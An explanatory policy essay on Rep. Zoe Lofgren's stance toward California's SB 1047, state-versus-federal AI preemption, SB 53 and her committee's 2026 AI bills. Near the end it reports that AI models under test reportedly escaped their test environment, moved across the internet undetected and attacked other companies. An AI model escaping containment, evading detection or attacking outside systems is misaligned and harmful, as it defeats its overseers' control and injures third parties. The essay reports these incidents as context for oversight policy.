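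The concern that large firms might influence the regulators had some basis. According to GovTech, Wiener accepted several amendments suggested by Anthropic, a leading AI developer, including the removal of the planned new agency. But the enrolled bill barred members of the Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated, and it reserved a seat for the open-source community. Google also opposed the bill, which it might not have done if it had expected the bill to protect its position.

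Critics also suspected that the members of Congress were repeating the industry's arguments. Gandhi wrote that their arguments "clearly echo talking points" from companies resisting regulation, and GovTech noted that they resembled concerns raised by Meta and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Neither gives figures for the technology industry's donations to the signatories or evidence that money shaped their views. Donations would not determine whether the arguments were sound. Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, made similar objections while supporting AI regulation in general.

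### Would companies have left California?

Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or decide not to release models in California. Newsom said in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, Roll Call reported.

Wiener replied that the same prediction about California's privacy law had been wrong. He added that SB 1047 applied to companies that did business in California, wherever they were located, so leaving the state would not exempt them. Gandhi made the same point and quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor of Silicon Valley's economy, who expected balanced regulation to strengthen the region's advantage.

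This is a good answer to the threat of moving a headquarters, because the bill's definition of a developer does not mention location. It is a less complete answer to the threat of withholding models. Wiener and Gandhi thought that no sensible company would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy, but Lofgren cited Meta, which had decided in July 2024 not to release its advanced multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in Europe, a larger economy than California.

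However, Meta's dispute in Europe was mainly about privacy law and the use of people's data for training, and Meta kept doing business there. If Wiener was right about the bill's reach, a company could not have escaped SB 1047 by withholding one model from Californians while selling them other things. It would have had to leave the California market entirely, which is much less likely.

Foley thought the bill might affect where developers located and how fast they could release new models. Gandhi said compliance would cost little but gave no figure. Lofgren's warning was plausible but unproven, because nobody in this exchange seriously estimated the bill's effect on California's economy.

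### Controlling materials instead of models

Lofgren and Eshoo argued that SB 1047 would have "minimal effect" on CBRN weapons because someone in another state could publish a dangerous model and Californians could download it. Partly for this reason, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools used to make such weapons.

If the bill covered every large developer doing business in California, it would have covered most large American developers, which weakens this example. The argument is stronger for a foreign developer with no business in the state. But a federal law on AI models would also be hard to apply to that developer, so this is a reason to doubt national rules as well as state ones.

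Physical controls have the advantage of working no matter which model an attacker uses, and a government could adopt them alongside safeguards on models. But they do little about cyberattacks or about a model causing damage with limited human oversight, two of the bill's other critical harms.

### What has happened since the veto

SB 1047 never took effect, so Lofgren's predictions were never tested directly. The closest test is SB 53, another Wiener bill, which has been in force since January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the bill to SB 1047 and to the working group on frontier models that Newsom set up after the veto.

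SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It also revived the plan for CalCompute, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed among the bill's subjects in July 2025. These are the parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had said she supported. The new law has no full shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, no mandatory annual audit and no customer checks for computing clusters. Lofgren does not appear to have taken a public position on it.

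SB 53 is only a partial test of Lofgren's predictions because it left out the provisions she expected to cause harm. If companies keep publishing weights and stay in California, that is evidence that they can tolerate public reporting, but little evidence of how they would have reacted to being responsible for other people's modifications. The law has also been in force for less than a year, and competition and the cost of training probably affect these decisions more than the law does.

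Companies are still publishing large models. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*). It passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. In October the French company Mistral published the weights of a trillion-parameter model (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. That strengthens Lofgren's point that powerful models would reach California from elsewhere whatever the state did.

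There is also now clear evidence that people misuse open models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The center described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Controls on laboratory equipment would not have stopped these attacks, and keeping weights private would not have stopped all of them, since some attackers used resold access.

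## Should Congress regulate AI instead of the states, and what has she done there?

An AI model that a company releases in one state soon reaches people in every other state and abroad. Partly for this reason, Lofgren and Eshoo thought California should leave regulation of the most powerful models to Congress. On 19 August 2024, they told Rivas that state legislatures should defer to federal efforts when "the federal interest is substantial", and that SB 1047 was such a case.

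They did not think federal law should always override state law. Both had fought in Congress to protect California's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions from being overridden. They thought AI should be treated differently, mainly because the United States could lose its lead over China in AI if it damaged innovation, and because only the federal government could negotiate AI rules with other countries and check that they complied.

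The point about negotiation is sound, but it doesn't explain why privacy should be treated differently from AI. Personal data crosses borders as easily as AI models do, and California passed its privacy law when Congress had no general one. The clean-air example fits their argument better, because Congress wrote California's special status into a national law.

A year later, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law gave a stronger reason for the distinction at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on state AI laws. He pointed out that a company does not train its model 50 times for 50 states, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). One state's rules on training therefore affect everyone. Frazier thought states could still experiment with rules on how people use AI, for example in schools and hospitals, because the effects stay mostly within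 their borders. SB 1047 regulated training and release, so on this view it was a matter for Congress. But a supporter of the bill could reply that if Congress does nothing, a state law with national reach may be the only protection anyone gets.

### Waiting for Congress

Wiener and Gandhi both objected that Congress had passed little technology law. Lofgren and Eshoo had asked California to defer to federal "efforts", not to a federal law, and they didn't say when Congress should finish. At the 2025 hearing, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, said that Congress had never regulated the internet or privacy in general, so the states had filled the gap and would do the same for AI.

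Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that Congress could act when it wanted to, citing the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law on intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. The example is fair, but it also helps the other side. California Democrats wrote in June 2025 that Congress had been able to learn from five years of state laws on the subject (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). Congress would have had less to learn from if states had deferred to it from the start.

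After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, asked Pelosi and the other California members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 to lead on a national law. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, reminded them that they had supported parts of the bill. The group wanted whistleblower protections above all, because restrictive non-disclosure agreements had kept AI company staff from telling federal officials about risks (MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

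The signatories could hardly object to federal versions of the SB 1047 provisions they had praised, so whether they pursued them was a reasonable test of their position. Lofgren's record is mixed. She and Eshoo had praised the bill's provisions on public computing for researchers, whistleblower protection and mandatory public reporting. Lofgren has since worked on a federal counterpart to the first, but the other two are not among the subjects of the ten AI bills her committee approved in June 2026.

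### The fight over preemption

Lofgren had asked California to hold back, but in 2025 the Trump administration wanted to stop all states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ban on state AI laws twice that year, first in a large budget bill and then in the annual defense bill, and removed it both times in the face of bipartisan opposition, according to AIP's FYI, a science policy news service. The first version would have lasted ten years, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In December, after the second attempt failed, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from them.

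Lofgren opposed this approach but still objected to SB 1047. She told the Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 that Wiener's bill had "overreached" on national security, and that the European Union was wrong to try to micromanage how AI systems work. She preferred to update existing laws in particular fields. But she called it "problematic" to preempt the states while Congress had nothing to put in place of their laws. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, agreed with her on that.

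On the day Trump signed the order, Lofgren said it was "not lawful" and that the president should work with both parties in Congress on a federal standard (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025)). In a statement prepared for a hearing on 14 January 2026, Lofgren (2026) wrote that the order let the administration decide which state laws were too burdensome and where billions of dollars should go, when neither Congress nor the state legislatures had given it that power. Her argument is about who may override state law, and it leaves Congress free to do so.

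She went further in the same statement, writing that without a federal framework "we should be encouraging states to experiment". She seems to have left that sentence out when she spoke, according to the hearing transcript (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*), but she still said that Congress should not preempt the states while doing nothing itself. She also told the hearing that Newsom had vetoed California legislation that was "beyond the scope of what a state should do". She did not name SB 1047. If she meant that bill, she was describing her own reasons more than Newsom's, because his veto message had left room for a California-only approach.

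Her colleagues also organized letters against preemption. On 26 November 2025, 81 House Democrats wrote to the leaders of Congress opposing both a moratorium and the planned executive order. They called SB 53, the narrower California law that followed SB 1047, "a common-sense framework". The list of signatories published by Rep. Doris Matsui's office includes Khanna, Bera and Pelosi, who had all opposed SB 1047, but not Lofgren. Matsui's announcement of an earlier letter, from June 2025, does not name the California members who joined it, so it is unclear whether Lofgren signed it. A missing signature is weak evidence of her position, since she condemned the order herself two weeks after the November letter.

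### Are her positions consistent?

There was no federal framework for advanced AI in August 2024 either, but Lofgren told California to wait rather than experiment. Her 2024 and 2026 statements are hard to reconcile if both are general rules.

Lofgren's statements fit together better as claims about different kinds of law. In January 2026 she was talking mainly about harms to individuals, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage suicide, and in September 2025 she had given online age verification as an example of something states could do. SB 1047 was about weapons, critical infrastructure and the training of models for a national market. Asking a legislature to reject a bill is also different from taking away its power to pass one, so someone can believe that California made a mistake and still think the president has no right to punish it.

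Lofgren has not said what a state should do about the most powerful models if Congress keeps failing to act. Her 2024 reasoning implies that the state should keep waiting, but her 2026 reasoning implies that it should experiment. Taking a position on SB 53 would be the obvious way to choose between the two, but she appears to have stayed out of that debate.

A proposal of June 2026 raised the question more sharply. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the Science Committee, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also place binding duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

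- They would have to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.
- The framework would have to cover the security of unpublished model weights, the response to serious safety incidents and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight.
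- Developers that broke the safety rules could be liable for up to $1 million a day.

Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

The draft comes close to what Lofgren asked for in 2024. It would make the development of powerful models a federal matter without leaving it unregulated, which had been her complaint about earlier preemption plans. Scott Peters, who signed the August 2024 letter to Newsom with her, helped release the draft. Trahan had signed the November letter against a moratorium, so she evidently saw a difference between merely preempting state laws and replacing them with federal ones.

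ARI opposed the draft, although it had wanted the California members to lead on a federal law. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a ceiling. His group's position is compatible with national rules that states can add to. Lofgren defended that kind of arrangement when she protected California's clean-air exemptions, so it is unclear from her record which side she would take.

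She does not appear to have commented on the draft in her own name. The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it the day it was released, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Lofgren is an ex officio co-chair of that commission because of her committee role (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025)). But Roll Call named three other members as its leaders, and one of them, Ted Lieu, said that the commission spoke only for itself. Its statement is therefore weak evidence of her own view. Lieu expected the commission to propose its own framework by the end of 2026.

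### Her committee's bills

Lofgren's work on federal AI legislation has mostly gone through the Science Committee, which approved nine AI bills in September 2024, the month of the veto. One was the CREATE AI Act, which Eshoo had introduced to give researchers access to computing power and data. Another would have put the AI Safety Institute into law under a different name. A third dealt with standards for companies that make synthetic DNA, an approach similar to controlling physical tools, which Lofgren and Eshoo had recommended as an alternative to SB 1047. None of these three became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

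On 25 June 2026 the committee approved ten AI bills, several of them new versions of the 2024 ones. Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describe them as follows. (NSF is the National Science Foundation, which funds research.)

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
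| AI Security and Innovation Act | Put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, to measure the risks of advanced AI and support research and evaluation |
| CREATE AI Act | Make permanent a pilot program that gives researchers and students computing power, data and tools |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act | Have NSF support training for people who can build trustworthy AI |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Have NIST set up a voluntary program to track security and safety flaws in AI |
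| READ AI Models Act | Have NIST develop voluntary guidance on documenting models, so that customers can compare them |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Have NIST support standards for tracing the origin of digital content, to counter fraud |
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Have NIST write voluntary guidelines for making federal data easier to use in training AI |
| NSF AI Education Act | Expand AI education and workforce training |
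| LIFT AI Act | Support AI teaching materials and teacher training in schools |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Develop standards for measuring how much energy and water data centers use |

None of the ten bills would require an AI developer to test a model, publish a safety plan or hold back a release. They would fund research and education, direct agencies to write standards or set up programs that companies can choose to join. Lofgren sponsored the Workforce for AI Trust Act with Frank Lucas, who had joined her letter to NIST in 2023, and she cosponsored the federal data bill. Her Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act, which was not among the ten, would not bind companies either, as its title indicates.

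The committee reported all ten bills favorably to the House, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. Lofgren hoped the House would take them up before the end of the Congress (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, 2026). None appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

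She also complained that Republicans had blocked Democratic priorities during the markup, naming data centers, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI. She did not mention safety duties for the developers of powerful models.

### Building up NIST and cutting it back

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most important of the ten bills for Lofgren's argument. In 2024 she said that the standards and evaluations a safety law needed did not exist yet, and CAISI is the federal body best placed to produce them. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it. The bill would give it that basis, and the committee approved it unanimously.

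Money was harder to agree on. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center through 2032; Congress provided at most $10 million for fiscal 2026. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also wanted more than $20 million. That amount is less than a fifth of the computing cost of training any model that SB 1047 would have covered. Testing is much cheaper than training, but the center would have many models to test and would compete with AI companies for staff.

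Meanwhile the administration was shrinking NIST, where the center is based. In 2025 Lofgren wrote letters opposing the staff cuts, and in September she told the Judiciary subcommittee that Trump's Department of Government Efficiency had "eviscerated" the agency. She did not see how NIST could do the work Congress expected of it. She also wanted the House to revive its bipartisan AI task force, which had not continued into the new Congress. At the January 2026 hearing Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, said the fiscal 2026 budget cut NIST by $325 million and would eliminate 500 jobs in its laboratory program. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, defended the changes as "a very appropriate look" at how such agencies were organized, Scientific American reported.

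Some Democrats were more encouraged by the administration's plans for AI testing. Don Beyer of Virginia welcomed its continued support for NIST's AI work and for CAISI, according to GovExec (2026). But giving an agency more work is not much use if it has fewer people to do it.

Lofgren fought the cuts, but they weaken her case for waiting. She had asked California to hold off while federal scientists developed better tests, and for much of the next two years those scientists had less support than she had assumed.

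### Binding rules for developers

The risks that SB 1047 was meant to address became more immediate for the committee in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were testing had hacked other organizations. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to the House speaker on 10 August that an OpenAI model had reportedly escaped its test environment, moved around the internet for days without detection and attacked another company. Anthropic had failed to detect three similar incidents for months. The 19 House Democrats who signed the letter, including Khanna but not Lofgren, wanted the companies' chief executives to testify under oath at open hearings.

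On 15 September the Science Committee held a bipartisan meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, the AI platform Hugging Face and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Lofgren's office announced it as a discussion of "Recent Loss of Control Events", according to Targeted News Service. The phrase referred to things that had already happened, whereas in 2024 she had criticized SB 1047 for putting hypothetical risks first. SB 1047's reporting rule would have covered some incidents of this kind.

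The committee's next AI hearing for which she issued a statement, on 1 December, focused instead on how AI is improving American lives and advancing discovery. The witnesses included the mathematician Terence Tao and a cofounder of the drug company Generate:Biomedicines (House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026)). The title Lofgren's office gave her statement referred to AI's impact on "the Scientific Enterprise", Targeted News Service reported.

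By then Congress also had proposals before it to regulate the most advanced models, including the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Lofgren is not known to have commented publicly on any of the three.

In her November statement about seeking to chair the committee, published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren did not commit to a particular AI bill. Her argument that states should defer to Congress would not count against a federal law, but her other two could. A federal ban on dangerous releases would depend on reliable tests as much as California's would, and it could discourage open-weight models in the same way.
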